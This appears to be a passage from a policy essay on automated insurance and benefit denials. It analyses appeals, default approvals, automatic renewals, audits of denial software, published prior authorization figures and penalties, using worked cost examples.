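In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are often unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Green proposes that an agency should have to show that its oversight works before relying on it. An insurer could test its doctors' oversight by adding claims it knows are valid to the batches marked for denial and counting how many the doctors approve.

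### What more process would cost

Insurers can fairly object that reviews cost money, which customers eventually pay through their premiums, and that extra steps delay care. The cost depends on which decisions need a review. If a doctor reviewed each of the 4.1 million prior authorization denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2024, at $150 per review, the total would be about $615 million, or roughly $12 for every request the insurers handled. The additional cost would be lower, because professionals already review many of these denials. Software could still approve the other requests immediately, so those patients would wait no longer.

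The objection is stronger for small claims. A $150 review costs more than Prather's hypothetical $140 blood test, so an insurer required to review such claims would save money by paying them all, including the invalid ones. A notice that names the missing evidence is much cheaper than a review. If a fixed rule rejected the claim, the program can print that rule in the letter, but a prediction based on data from thousands of patients is harder to explain.

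Stewart would give people stronger rights where the stakes are higher, with full testing rights in health care and more limited ones in insurance. A health insurance denial falls into both categories, so a legislator would have to choose which rights apply. Reserving the expensive rights for large sums saves money, but it gives the weakest protection to people with small claims, who have the least reason to appeal. Stewart also argues that letting people examine decisions helps organisations find faults they would otherwise miss. This argument is most persuasive for organisations that lose money through their mistakes, because an insurer that profits from its mistakes has less reason to look for them.

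### Who has to act first

Most of these rights still require the person to make the first move.

| Right | Who must act first | Effect on the cost of contesting |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons in the denial letter | The payer | Lowers it if the reason names the missing evidence |
| A copy of the claim file | The person | Lowers it, after one more request |
| GDPR limit on fully automated decisions | The organisation | None, but may prevent some decisions |
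| GDPR explanation, human intervention and contest | The person | Lowers it if the explanation is usable; a trade secret dispute raises it |
| AI Act explanation | The person | Uncertain, because the organisation need not release its evidence |
| Clinician review of medical necessity denials | The payer | None, but prevents wrong denials if the clinician reads the file |
| State inspection of an insurer's software | The regulator | None for the individual |
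| Independent review | Usually the person | Adds a step, but gives her a reviewer who doesn't work for the insurer |

A right that people have to exercise themselves can still help many of them. In the earlier example of 10,000 wrongly denied claims, the insurer paid 1,620. Suppose a better notice raised the share of people who understood the letter from 80% to 90%, the share who learned they could appeal from 75% to 95%, and the share who collected their evidence from 60% to 80%. The insurer would then pay about 3,080 claims, nearly twice as many, and keep the money for the other 6,920.

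A clinician who reviewed every denial before the letters went out could achieve the same result by catching about 17% of the wrong denials. Her review would also help some patients who never open their post. The least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment caught slightly more than 17% of the software's errors, but they had looked at the scans themselves.

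## Changing what happens when nobody appeals

Most rights to an explanation or a review help only the people who use them. Under a default reversal, the organisation has to act instead of the person affected, so Ellen Prather could throw her letter away without necessarily losing her $1,900. Governments already use such rules in health insurance, public benefits and air travel. The rules work best when the organisation already holds the facts it needs, and worst when it can restore the old default by asking for one more document or issuing a quick denial.

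### Forwarding denials to an independent reviewer

When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects a patient's appeal, it must send the file to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does nothing more. According to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, the reviewer has 72 hours to decide an urgent case, 30 days for most care the patient hasn't yet received, and 60 days for a payment dispute. If the insurer misses its deadline for answering an appeal, the appeal counts as denied and also goes to the reviewer, according to the patient guide Medicare Interactive.

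In marketplace plans, patients have to request independent review, and about 4% of those who lose an appeal do so. Automatically forwarding every lost appeal would raise that to 100%, which increases w, the chance that an appeal eventually succeeds. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies $1,000 claims, 12% of people appeal, the insurer reverses half of those denials, and an independent reviewer would reverse 80% of the denials the insurer upholds. With the earlier costs of $5 per denial and $100 per appeal, the insurer gains an average of $921 per denial if 4% of losing patients go on to the reviewer, and $875 if all of them do. The gain falls by only about 5% because forwarding starts after a first appeal, which 88% of people never file.

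Independent reviewers received 165,000 Medicare Advantage cases in 2022 and overturned about 5,000 denials, or 3%, down from 7.1% in 2016, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*. Forwarding cases to reviewers may help more by leading insurers to concede strong appeals beforehand, if they want to protect their star ratings. A low reversal rate is also expected when weak cases are forwarded along with strong ones, but it could mean that reviewers defer too readily to insurers.

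An insurer could avoid forwarding a case by dismissing the appeal, for example as too late, instead of rejecting it. The patient then has 65 days to ask the reviewer in writing to look at the dismissal, so the insurer again benefits if the patient does nothing. Regulators could look for this by comparing insurers' dismissal rates.

#### The same 1,000 denials under two systems

A more ambitious rule would send every denial to a reviewer, even if nobody appealed. At the 2024 Medicare Advantage rates reported by KFF, 1,000 denials lead to 115 appeals and 93 reversals. The comparison below counts all 93 reversals as corrected errors. It applies the 2019 audit's estimated error rate of about 11% to the 885 denials that nobody appealed, which adds 97 errors, for a total of 190.

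It also assumes that 46 of the successful appeals, about half, depended on a document the insurer didn't have, and that reviewers make no mistakes. The $100 cost of each review is invented.

| | People must appeal | Automatic review of the existing file | Automatic review, and people can add documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 115 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors corrected | 93 | 144 | 190 |
| Errors left | 97 | 46 | 0 |
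| Cost of reviews | $11,500 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost per error corrected | $124 | $694 | $526 |

Automatic review can't simply replace appeals. A reviewer who read only Prather's existing file would have found no record of physiotherapy and upheld the denial. If people can still add documents, automatic review corrects 97 more errors than appeals alone, at a cost of about $910 per additional correction. That is reasonable for a nursing home denial but not for the denial of a $140 blood test.

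Real reviewers would also make mistakes in patients' favour. If they overturned 5% of the 810 correct denials, the insurer would pay about 40 claims it didn't owe, and its customers would eventually pay for them through higher premiums.

The main benefit of automatic review might be that the insurer would issue fewer wrong denials. Automatic review raises the appeal rate, a, to 100%. Under the earlier assumptions, this cuts the insurer's gain from wrongly denying a $1,000 claim from $887 to $95. If reviewers caught 90% of wrong denials instead of 80%, the insurer would lose $5 per wrong denial.

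### Approval when a deadline passes

In some American states, a prior authorization request counts as approved if the insurer doesn't answer it in time. North Dakota has given insurers seven days to answer ordinary requests and 72 hours to answer urgent ones since January 2026, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *State laws now in effect push insurers for quicker prior authorization responses*.

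This protects patients when an insurer fails to answer, but not when it denies a request on time. The insurer no longer gains by never answering, but every term in the formula for a wrong denial stays the same. An insurer whose software can issue a denial for $5 never has to miss a deadline. Suppose it reaches the last day with 100 unread requests for $1,000 procedures. It can let them be approved and owe up to $100,000, or deny them all for $500 and reconsider the few that people appeal. In a German case published by Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's legal database, the insurer warned that short deadlines risked hasty refusals and would push disputes into the appeals process. Requiring a clinician to review each denial reduces this risk if the clinician has time to read the file.

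Insurers can also pause the deadline by asking for more documents. Hawaii automatically approves a request if the insurer doesn't respond within 48 hours, according to a chart of state laws from NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators. But asking for more information prevents the automatic approval, and a doctor who doesn't send the information within 24 hours has to start again. Tennessee's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, is stricter on insurers because they must ask for all the information they need within the original deadline, and the request can still be approved automatically if they fail to respond again.

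Approval by default can do little for people who don't know about it, as Germany's experience shows. Public health insurers there must decide requests within a fixed period, which is five weeks if they consult their medical advisory service, or the request counts as approved. Sander, Albrecht and colleagues estimated in *Studie zu Leistungsbewilligungen und -ablehnungen durch Krankenkassen*, a study for the government's patient commissioner that ended in 2017, that insurers received more than 26 million requests and missed very few deadlines. They reimbursed patients for only 86 of those missed deadlines, or 0.7%. Fewer than half of the people surveyed knew that a deadline existed. Insurers explained the low number of reimbursements differently, saying that patients preferred to receive care through the insurer rather than buy it and claim the money back.

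That preference has mattered more since May 2020, when Germany's Federal Social Court narrowed the rule. According to the Bundessozialgericht's *Terminbericht Nr. 19/20* (2020), a missed deadline no longer entitles the patient to the treatment itself. She can buy it in good faith and reclaim the cost, but the insurer can still decide the request, and once a refusal is final, she can no longer buy the treatment at the insurer's expense. The court saw no reason to give people treatment that public insurance doesn't cover just because the insurer was late. The remaining right is of little use to a patient who can't pay upfront.

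German insurers have also disputed when the deadline passes. In a case described in LSG München (2021), an insurer sent two identically worded extension letters, and the patient argued that the first had arrived after the deadline. In a separate case, the Bundessozialgericht (2022) ruled that an insurer relying on the five-week period must prove that the patient received notice of the medical consultation.

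### Making the organisation prove a debt

The burden of proof matters even more when an organisation claims money back. Robodebt required people to disprove debts estimated from their average income, and those who didn't reply owed the estimated amount. If the department had needed to prove each debt, it couldn't have claimed money from Daniel Reid just because he didn't reply. It would have needed his payslips, which would have shown that he earned nothing while on benefits.

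This rule raises c, the cost of issuing a decision. If obtaining an employer's records costs $150, an agency won't pursue a suspected debt of $100. For a suspected debt of $2,200, roughly the Robodebt average, the records are worth obtaining if the debt has more than about a 7% chance of being real. The agency would still investigate large discrepancies but could no longer collect money from them just by sending letters.

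An agency that checks each case will pursue far fewer debts, as Australia did before Robodebt, and will miss some people who were overpaid. Someone who hid cash earnings may also benefit from staying silent, because no payslips exist. One compromise is to let the agency draw conclusions from silence only if it can prove that the person received its letter and it already has evidence that they earned money in the fortnights concerned.

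An agency can evade the rule by treating weak evidence as proof. Australia's department accepted averages as sufficient evidence for years, so a law that shifts the burden of proof also has to state what evidence is enough.

### Paying until the appeal is decided

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that people on welfare had a right to a hearing before the state stopped their payments. Otherwise, someone who still qualified might have nothing to live on while she waited for a hearing.

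Medicaid has a similar rule. eCFR's *§ 431.230 Maintaining services* generally requires the state to keep providing a service until the hearing decision if the person receives the required notice and asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect. The state can stop earlier if the hearing establishes that the only dispute is over law or policy and the state promptly tells the person.

If the payer must keep paying during an appeal, it saves nothing by delaying and has a reason to decide quickly. This removes the gain from delay, which the basic formula omits. Under such a rule, Gene Lokken's family would not have had to find the money for his nursing home immediately.

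If a person keeps receiving Medicaid services during an appeal and then loses, the state may recover the cost of those services, as the National Health Law Program's *Recoupment Following an Adverse Medicaid Appeal* explains. Suppose a disabled woman receives $1,000 of home care a month, her hearing takes three months, and she has a 60% chance of winning. If she keeps the care while she waits, she faces a 40% chance of a $3,000 debt. With no savings, she might reasonably give up the care or drop the appeal. Cancelling such debts would remove the fear of owing money, but it would also reward hopeless appeals with three more months of services.

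The person also has to act quickly. Under Oregon's *OAR 410-141-3910*, a Medicaid member who loses an appeal to her plan has 10 days to request both a hearing and continued benefits, counted from the date the plan sends its decision. If the letter takes four days to arrive, she has six left. A plan could try to reduce requests by using slow post or putting the warning about repayment at the top of the letter. Continuing the service automatically until the deadline for requesting a hearing would at least protect people while they decide.

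### Renewing benefits from existing records

A state can prevent many Medicaid cut-offs by checking wage records and other data before asking anyone for a form. Federal rules require states to try this first. Of the people whose coverage states had renewed by September 2024, 61% had not needed a form, according to KFF's *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker*. These people never faced k, the cost of contesting, because they were not denied coverage.

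How many people are renewed automatically depends heavily on the software. In July 2023, Oregon renewed 86% of people automatically and Pennsylvania less than 5%. A team of six from the US Digital Service, a federal technology unit, visited states and examined the rules in their renewal systems. Farrell's *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements* describes mistakes such as multiplying quarterly income by 12 to estimate annual income. Hawaii fixed one set of faults in two weeks.

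Farrell and colleagues took four of the states that received help and compared them with other states. Automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points and total renewals by 7.7 points, while procedural denials fell by 8.3 points. So for every 100 extra automatic renewals, about 36 more people kept their coverage, and the other 64 would probably have renewed anyway by returning the form. Farrell worked on the project, but TechTarget's *Study* reports the same results from the journal *Health Affairs*, and later events also support them.

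Temporary federal waivers made automatic renewal easier until they expired in June 2025. States could still use some of the options, but California and New Hampshire dropped most of them. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026) covers the next quarter.

| State | Automatic renewals, April–June 2025 | July–September 2025 | All renewals, April–June 2025 | July–September 2025 |
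|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 78.0% | 35.7% | 90.8% | 69.2% |
| New Hampshire | 74.4% | 26.8% | 86.6% | 64.2% |

No other state's automatic renewal rate fell by more than 10 points. Some people who lost coverage may no longer have qualified, and CMS warns that some states undercount automatic renewals. But the share of California's cut-offs made for procedural reasons rose from 65% to 82%, which suggests that unreturned paperwork caused most of the extra losses.

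Automatic renewal can also continue coverage for someone whose pay has recently risen, because wage records arrive late. States can limit these overpayments by checking the data again between renewals. Mistakenly cutting people off also costs money. Medicaid spends up to $500 each time someone loses coverage and returns, according to Public Health Post's *Medicaid Renewal and the Risks of Unenrollment*.

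A state that wants fewer renewals can choose not to connect useful data, or it can ask for forms more often. Under the 2025 federal law, adults in the expansion group will need a full eligibility check every six months instead of every year, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026). If each check wrongly removes 5% of the people who qualify, two checks a year remove almost 10%. The law also delays for ten years the enforcement of many rules meant to simplify enrolment, according to KFF's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*.

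### Exempting reliable doctors

Insurers can also skip prior authorization for doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, a practice known as gold carding. A 2021 Texas law requires it. NAIC's *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025) explains that a doctor qualifies for a particular service after making at least five requests for it, with at least 90% approved. The insurer must work out who qualifies and tell them. Medicare's WISeR pilot also uses a 90% threshold.

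An exemption prevents the denial, so the insurer can't gain from a patient's failure to appeal. But only 3% of clinicians in Texas qualified for one, according to testimony from the state's insurance department reported by MDedge.

Some of the 97% who didn't qualify may have been reliable. Each insurer assesses each service separately, so a doctor who sends one insurer 40 requests spread evenly over ten services makes only four for each, too few to qualify for any. The Texas Legislature heard complaints that doctors couldn't reach the threshold in six months, and in 2025 it extended the assessment period to a year.

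Some doctors may not have known whether they were exempt. In the Texas Medical Association's *Shielding the Gold Card Law*, one doctor said no insurer had contacted his practice about an exemption. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) notes that doctors who work from several offices can easily miss posted notices. An insurer could also keep a doctor below 90% by denying a few more requests, or approve the exemption and then refuse to pay after treatment. Rules the Texas Department of Insurance proposed in 2026 would make annual data on exemptions public and let doctors take a refused exemption to independent review.

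Insurers object that less review means higher premiums. The actuarial firm Milliman, working for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, estimated that abolishing prior authorization would raise premiums by almost $30 per member per month. When South Carolina's Medicaid program dropped the requirement for one kind of behavioural health care in 2014, weekly costs reportedly rose from $300,000 to $2 million, and the state later restored it.

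Both examples involve removing review for everyone, including the doctors most likely to abuse its absence. They are much weaker evidence against exempting only doctors with a good record, though NAIC cites research suggesting that exemptions can also increase the use of care. Arkansas accounts for this risk by letting insurers keep prior authorization for a particular drug if the state's pharmacy and medical boards agree.

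### Refunds that nobody has to request

Before 2024, some airlines that cancelled flights offered passengers vouchers and discouraged them from asking for cash, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Airlines must now give refunds for canceled flights instantly*. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024) required airlines to refund passengers automatically after a cancellation or significant change, unless the passengers accepted another flight, a voucher or other compensation. Delays of more than three hours on domestic flights or six hours on international flights counted as significant, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Airline Refund Rules Go Into Effect Today*. Airlines had seven business days to refund credit card purchases.

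Suppose an airline cancels a flight with 150 passengers who each paid $200 and want their money back. If refunds require a claim and only 40% of passengers file one, the airline keeps $18,000. With automatic refunds, k falls to zero and the airline repays the full $30,000. Fraud is difficult because passengers don't submit anything, and the airline already knows which flights it cancelled and who paid.

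An airline can still reduce what it pays by making the voucher easier to accept than the refund, or by keeping a delay just under three hours. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2024) expected the rule changes to add significant costs across the industry, which could fall hardest on low-cost airlines. Much of that cost would be money airlines already owed, but if fares rose to cover it, passengers who had always claimed their refunds would pay slightly more.

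Medical claims are harder to refund automatically because somebody has to judge whether the patient needed the care. But an insurer doesn't need a new medical judgement to correct a known software fault. After the 2022 audit found the tax-number fault, for example, an automatic refund rule would have required the insurer to recheck the 163 other requests that might have been affected and pay whatever it owed, without waiting for complaints. The rule would also give insurers a reason not to look for such faults, because each one they found could cost them far more than a single appeal.

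## Audits, published figures and penalties

An insurer can lose money by finding its own errors, so someone else has to look for them. Audits can show how much work an appeal takes, how many denials are wrong and whether software is increasing that number. But audits will change little if wrong denials are still profitable, so the results have to affect what payers and vendors earn. Error rates can't be worked out from the figures American payers now publish, and the law rarely makes a payer spend more on a wrong denial than the claim would have cost.

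### Timing every step

A sludge audit measures the work an organisation demands of people. Sunstein, who proposed the idea, wants institutions to regularly review the burdens they impose, choose the least burdensome way of reaching each goal, and drop any burden that outweighs its benefits.

The Australian state of New South Wales turned this into a seven-step procedure, set out in the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Reducing sludge in complaint-handling* (2026). A team maps everything a person has to do, including tasks the organisation never sees, and collects data on them. It estimates how long each task takes, rates how difficult it is, and checks for barriers that shut out particular groups. The team then analyses the results and designs changes, and a follow-up audit measures whether they worked.

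An audit of Ellen Prather's eleven hours might look like this.

| Step | Hours | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what the letter means and how to appeal | 2 | Write a clearer letter |
| Phoning the insurer to learn which rule she failed | 3 | Name the rule in the letter |
| Getting the treatment notes from the clinic | 3 | Ask the clinic |
| Writing the appeal | 2 | Accept the notes without a written argument |
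| Sending it and checking that it arrived | 1 | Confirm receipt online |

Asking the clinic before deciding would have saved her all eleven hours.

Past audits have found obstacles that nobody seems to have intended. Brazil's government found that people were giving up on recovering their online accounts after a message told them to wait 48 hours, when the real wait was under 30 minutes, according to the OECD's *Reducing friction in public services*. Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines, found that people thought it was still handling complaints that staff had marked as finished. In an insurance appeal, that misunderstanding could cause someone to miss the deadline for independent review.

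Some audits led to measurable changes. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* reports that clearer messages to building licence applicants cut follow-up enquiries by 32%, and that changes to a free tree scheme cut the time customers spent by 73%. In Galassi and Owers' *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*, a talk about more than 110 audits in the state, Owers says the heritage agency cut 41 hours from processing one kind of planning referral. One of the agency's employees had tried to nominate an item for the heritage register and found the process nearly impossible.

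These results come from the agencies and the unit that promotes the method, and the teams volunteered. None of them profited when people gave up. An insurer that does profit could use the same map to find the steps that discourage the most appeals and leave them in place. *Deceptive choice architecture and behavioral audits* (Mills, 2024) proposes that regulators use behavioural audits on firms, which would be safer than leaving the map to the insurer.

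An audit should also record how many people drop out at each step, as well as how long the others take, because total hours can fall when appealing gets harder. If 60 people each spend 11 hours appealing, the total is 660 hours. If the insurer makes appealing so unpleasant that only 20 people file and each spends 20 hours, the total falls to 400, and the process appears to have improved.

A fall in appeals is also hard to interpret. The NSW guide reports that a clearer outcome letter, which acknowledged the person's bad experience, led to fewer requests for internal review at the state's early learning regulator. The letter may have helped people understand a correct decision, or its courtesy may have persuaded some of them to accept a wrong one. Finding out would require re-examining the decisions.

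When auditors find a step that serves no purpose, removing it is usually better than reminding people to complete it. In an experiment by Tasoff and Letzler that Sunstein describes, people thought they had about an 80% chance of sending in a rebate form within 30 days, but 31% did. Reminders made no difference, while removing the need to print and sign a page raised the rate to about 54%. A reminder postcard helped in the Pennsylvania food stamp experiment, however, so reminders are worth testing where a step has to stay.

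Estimates of time saved need checking too. Sunstein assumes that people use an American scheme for faster airport security 20 million times a year and save 20 minutes each time, and he calculates a yearly saving of 400 million hours, worth at least $1 billion. Those assumptions actually give 400 million minutes, or about 6.7 million hours, worth $180 million at $27 an hour.

### Re-deciding a random sample

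A sludge audit can show that an appeal takes eleven hours, but not whether the original decisions were wrong. Checking that requires reviewing a random sample of the decisions again.

The sample can be small. If p is the true error rate and E is the margin of error, the number of cases needed for 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

The formula gives the largest sample size when p is 50%, so an auditor with no estimate of the error rate should use that value. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n is then 385, and for 3 points it is 1,068. If earlier audits suggest an error rate of about 13%, 174 cases are enough for the 5-point margin. The number of denials hardly affects the sample size. An insurer that issued 10,000 would need a sample of 370, and one that issued millions would need 385.

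At $150 a file, 385 reviews cost $57,750, or about 29 cents per denial for an insurer that issues 200,000 denials a year. Comparisons cost more, because an auditor who wants the same precision for nursing stays and for back scans needs 385 reviews of each.

U.S. states have audited samples of denied unemployment insurance claims since August 2001. According to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state samples 150 denials a year of each of three types. "Monetary" denials are usually issued because the person earned too little before claiming, "separation" denials concern how the job ended, and "nonseparation" denials cover other reasons, such as not looking for work. Trained investigators then reconstruct each case.

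Unemployment insurance denials have error rates similar to those in the inspector general's 2022 audit of Medicare Advantage. In 2020, the national averages were 17.7% for monetary denials, 10.3% for separation denials and 13.1% for other denials, according to *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) by NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights. New Mexico got 45% of its monetary denials wrong. NELP's *Workers Denied* puts the overall range at 9% to 19% over ten years. No payer of unemployment benefits was keeping the savings as profit, so error rates of this size don't by themselves show that anyone is trying to gain from mistakes.

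The programme also calculates a second rate that leaves out errors the agency was already correcting or that an appeal had put right. The gap between the two rates shows how many mistakes the ordinary process catches. A health insurer could publish the same pair of numbers.

#### Who should decide, and on what evidence

Reviewers who re-decide cases should not work for the payer's claims department or earn anything from the result. In unemployment insurance, they work in a separate unit of the state agency, and that unit can disagree with the agency's official decision. For a private insurer, the regulator should draw the sample and pay outside clinicians a fixed fee per file. Reviewers would be kept from simply going along with the insurer if the sample included some approved claims and the original decisions were hidden.

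Reviewers should judge whether each decision was correct twice, first on the file as it stood and then after asking for anything missing. Prather's denial passes the first test but fails the second. A payer whose decisions often fail the first test is misreading its files, while one whose decisions often pass the first but fail the second is deciding before it has the evidence.

Getting that extra evidence is hard. Unemployment investigators may contact claimants, employers and others, but in the 2024 figures they did not interview the claimant in 56% of monetary cases, 50% of separation cases and 41% of other cases. Someone who didn't answer the original letter may not answer the auditor either, so even a good re-review can miss mistakes affecting the people who are hardest to reach.

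A payer can also try to keep cases out of the sample by recording a denial as an "incomplete request" or persuading the person to withdraw. The unemployment programme excludes withdrawn claims, so anyone using its design to audit a profit-making insurer should sample withdrawals and incomplete requests separately.

Finally, errors found in an audit aren't always corrected. The programme has a category for wrong denials that the state can no longer change because of rules on finality. A law requiring re-review should let reviewers reopen those cases. It should also require the payer to search for similar errors outside the sample, because correcting 50 errors in a sample of 385 leaves thousands uncorrected.

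### Auditing the model

Re-review can show that 13% of an insurer's denials were wrong, but finding out whether software contributed, and how, requires a model audit. The auditor first needs a list of the systems in use, which can be hard to get. Mello and colleagues mention one large insurer with 1,000 AI tools and think meaningful oversight of so many is unrealistic. A regulator could start with the tools that can lead to a denial, including those that only choose which requests staff will see.

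For each one, the auditor would work through the following:

- **Training data.** How did the developers label past denials that nobody appealed? If they labelled them all as correct, the model has learned from silence.
- **Target.** What total was the team trying to improve? The CVS calculation described earlier counted wrongful approvals as a cost but left out wrongful denials.
- **Threshold.** Who chose the cut-off, and what did they expect other settings to save? The auditor can run old requests through the model at several settings and count the valid claims that each one would have sent to staff or rejected.
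- **Staff incentives.** Do targets, bonuses or discipline depend on denials, or on matching the software's forecast? Written policies won't settle this, so the auditor needs appraisals and pay records.

In *What Should Worry All Insurers* (2017), the law firm Bradley advises insurers to make sure that a plaintiff's lawyer can't portray internal goals or performance reviews as giving staff a personal motive to deny valid claims. An insurer can follow that advice by removing the motive or by wording the documents more carefully. Comparing reviewers' bonuses with their denial rates would help an auditor tell which the insurer had done.

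#### Testing for people who won't appeal

The most important test is whether valid claims fare worse when they come from people who are unlikely to appeal. An auditor could use past denials to estimate how likely each person is to appeal, based on facts such as age, language, the amount at stake and whether a hospital would lose money. The auditor could then group claims by that estimate and re-decide a random sample of the denials in each group.

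Suppose there are 10,000 claims in each of two groups, and every approval was correct.

| | Likely to appeal | Unlikely to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 800 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials, estimated from re-review | 80 | 300 |
| All valid claims | 9,280 | 9,300 |
| Share of valid claims denied | 0.9% | 3.2% |

The insurer denies valid claims from the second group nearly four times as often, even though the two groups' denial rates, 8% and 10%, are similar. The auditor can then send the same medical file through the software twice, changing only a detail such as the patient's language or address. If the answer changes, the software causes at least part of the gap. If it doesn't, the cause may be staff, or details the test didn't change.

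A gap would give the insurer notice of the problem, but it would not prove intent, because a model that has learned from people not appealing can produce one by accident. The auditor should keep the estimates confidential, because a dishonest insurer could use them to target people who are unlikely to appeal.

Mello and her co-authors also want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a professional assesses complex ones without seeing an AI summary that recommends denial. An attestation is easy to sign, but auditors could check it against computer logs showing which version of a tool ran on each claim and what the reviewer opened before deciding. Without those logs, an insurer could show the auditor a compliant version of its software and use another on actual claims.

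### The figures due by 31 March 2026

Publishing figures costs less than any of these audits. A 2024 CMS rule required Medicare Advantage insurers, Medicaid programmes and plans, and insurers on HealthCare.gov to post their prior authorization figures for 2025 on their websites by 31 March 2026. The figures had to include the percentages of requests approved and denied, the percentage of ordinary denials reversed on appeal, and the average and median time to a decision. The rule does not cover prescription drugs.

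According to figures KFF collected, the largest insurers denied 12% of ordinary requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in privately run Medicaid plans and 18% in the marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, Elevance denied 5% and UnitedHealth 17%, while the share of appealed denials that were reversed ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to over 90% at Centene. The median wait for an ordinary decision was about a day in all three markets, so the typical patient gets a quick answer, though a minority may still wait very long.

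Estimates of how many payers complied vary widely. Artificer Health's *CMS-0057-F Compliance Scorecard* (2026), based on an automated search by a technology vendor in May, found evidence of published figures for about 10% of 1,276 payers. Forvis Mazars' *CMS-0057-F Using Public Payor Prior Authorization Data* (2026) cites a database that put the share of plans at 92% by 21 July. Late publication could explain some of the difference, but the search probably also missed pages that were hard to find. KFF couldn't find the marketplace figures for CVS. In July, CMS told insurers that figures don't count as public if people can't reach them by navigating the website normally.

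#### What the figures omit

Insurers must publish the share of appeals that succeeded but not the number of appeals, which is the most serious omission. In the marketplace, insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials, which could mean 43 out of 100 or 43,000 out of 100,000. An insurer that publishes a reversal rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. Without the appeal rate, readers can't calculate even the wide bounds given earlier for the error rate, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Medicare Advantage is an exception because its insurers already report appeal counts to CMS separately.

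The figures also combine every kind of care, so they could hide a rise like the one in UnitedHealthcare's denials of post-acute care. No public figures cover private employers' self-funded plans.

An insurer can lower its denial rate without denying fewer requests. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests and denies 150, or 15%. If it starts requiring prior authorization for a routine test and approves all 2,000 of the new requests, its denial rate falls to 5%, even though it still denies 150 and has added 2,000 forms. Gold carding, which exempts reliable doctors from prior authorization, raises the denial rate because it removes requests that the insurer would have approved. KFF found in earlier work that Medicare Advantage insurers with more requests per member tended to deny a smaller share, so denials per member were similar across companies. Publishing denials per 1,000 members would make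 adding routine requests a much less useful tactic.

In 2026, CMS proposed requiring counts, standard definitions, figures on drugs and the number of requests still denied after appeal, but not figures for each type of service. It is separately testing more detailed reporting by Medicare Advantage insurers, and the administration has indicated that this reporting will become mandatory from the 2027 plan year.

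Detailed figures can lead regulators to act. Massachusetts made insurers submit data by type of service in 2025, then banned prior authorization for a range of care from in-network doctors. The ban covered some services with many requests and high approval rates, such as physical therapy. A single percentage for each insurer could not have identified these services.

### A penalty that removes the gain

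Even accurate figures leave the money where it was. The earlier formula for the gain from a wrong denial assumed that a payer that loses an appeal owes only the original claim. Suppose it must also pay a penalty, F, for each denial reversed. The share of wrong denials reversed is a × w, so the gain becomes

G = V(1 − a × w) − a × h − c − a × w × F

Setting G to zero gives the penalty at which a wrong denial no longer pays:

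F = (V(1 − a × w) − a × h − c) / (a × w)

For the earlier $1,000 claim, with a 12% appeal rate and an 80% chance of success, the numerator is again $887. Dividing by 0.096, the share of denials reversed, gives about $9,240, more than nine times the claim. The multiple is large because the penalty for each reversed denial has to offset the gains from more than nine others that stand.

| Appeal rate | Penalty needed, $1,000 claim | Penalty needed, $140 claim |
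|---|---|---|
| 1% | $123,250 | $16,610 |
| 12% | $9,240 | $1,141 |
| 50% | $1,363 | $73 |
| 100% | $119 | None |

Audits can lower the necessary penalty. If regulators re-decided a random 25% of unappealed denials, found every error and charged the same penalty for each, the payer would have to pay on 31.6% of its wrong denials instead of 9.6%. The penalty needed on the $1,000 claim would fall to about $2,110. Re-deciding a quarter of all small claims would cost too much, but a regulator could re-decide a quarter of the denials for nursing stays.

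A penalty of nine times the claim would be unfair to an insurer that denied Prather's scan on an incomplete file and paid once it saw the notes. The law could limit the penalty to cases where the file already held enough evidence, or where the insurer had not asked for what was missing. Without the second condition, an insurer could avoid penalties by keeping its files incomplete.

The penalty would not necessarily lead payers to approve every claim. Suppose 12% of people appeal correct denials of $1,000 claims, and reviewers wrongly overturn one in ten of the denials appealed. The expected penalty is about $111 per denial, far less than the $1,000 saved. If reviewers were often wrong, though, insurers would start paying invalid claims and raise premiums to cover them.

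Payers would have a much stronger reason to fight appeals, because losing one would cost $10,240 instead of $1,000. It could be worth hiring a lawyer to defend the denial of a $1,000 scan. Charging the penalty only for losses at independent review would encourage payers to concede good appeals early, but they would still profit from everyone who didn't appeal. Penalties for errors found in random audits are harder to avoid, because payers don't know in advance which cases to settle.

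The effect of a penalty also depends on who receives it. If Prather got the whole penalty, an appeal with a 3% chance of success would be worth about $307 on average, slightly more than her $300 of effort, and people would file many more nearly hopeless appeals. Paying her $300 for her time and the rest to a public fund would compensate her without encouraging such appeals.

#### What people recover now

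Under ERISA, which covers most insurance through private employers, a worker who wins a suit over a wrong denial mostly recovers the benefit the plan already owed, though a judge can add legal fees. In *Pilot Life Insurance Co. v. Dedeaux* (1987), the Supreme Court held that ERISA displaces state-law bad-faith claims over these plans. F is therefore close to zero. If one wrong denial in 10,000 led to a $20,000 award of legal fees, the payer's expected cost would rise by $2 per wrong denial.

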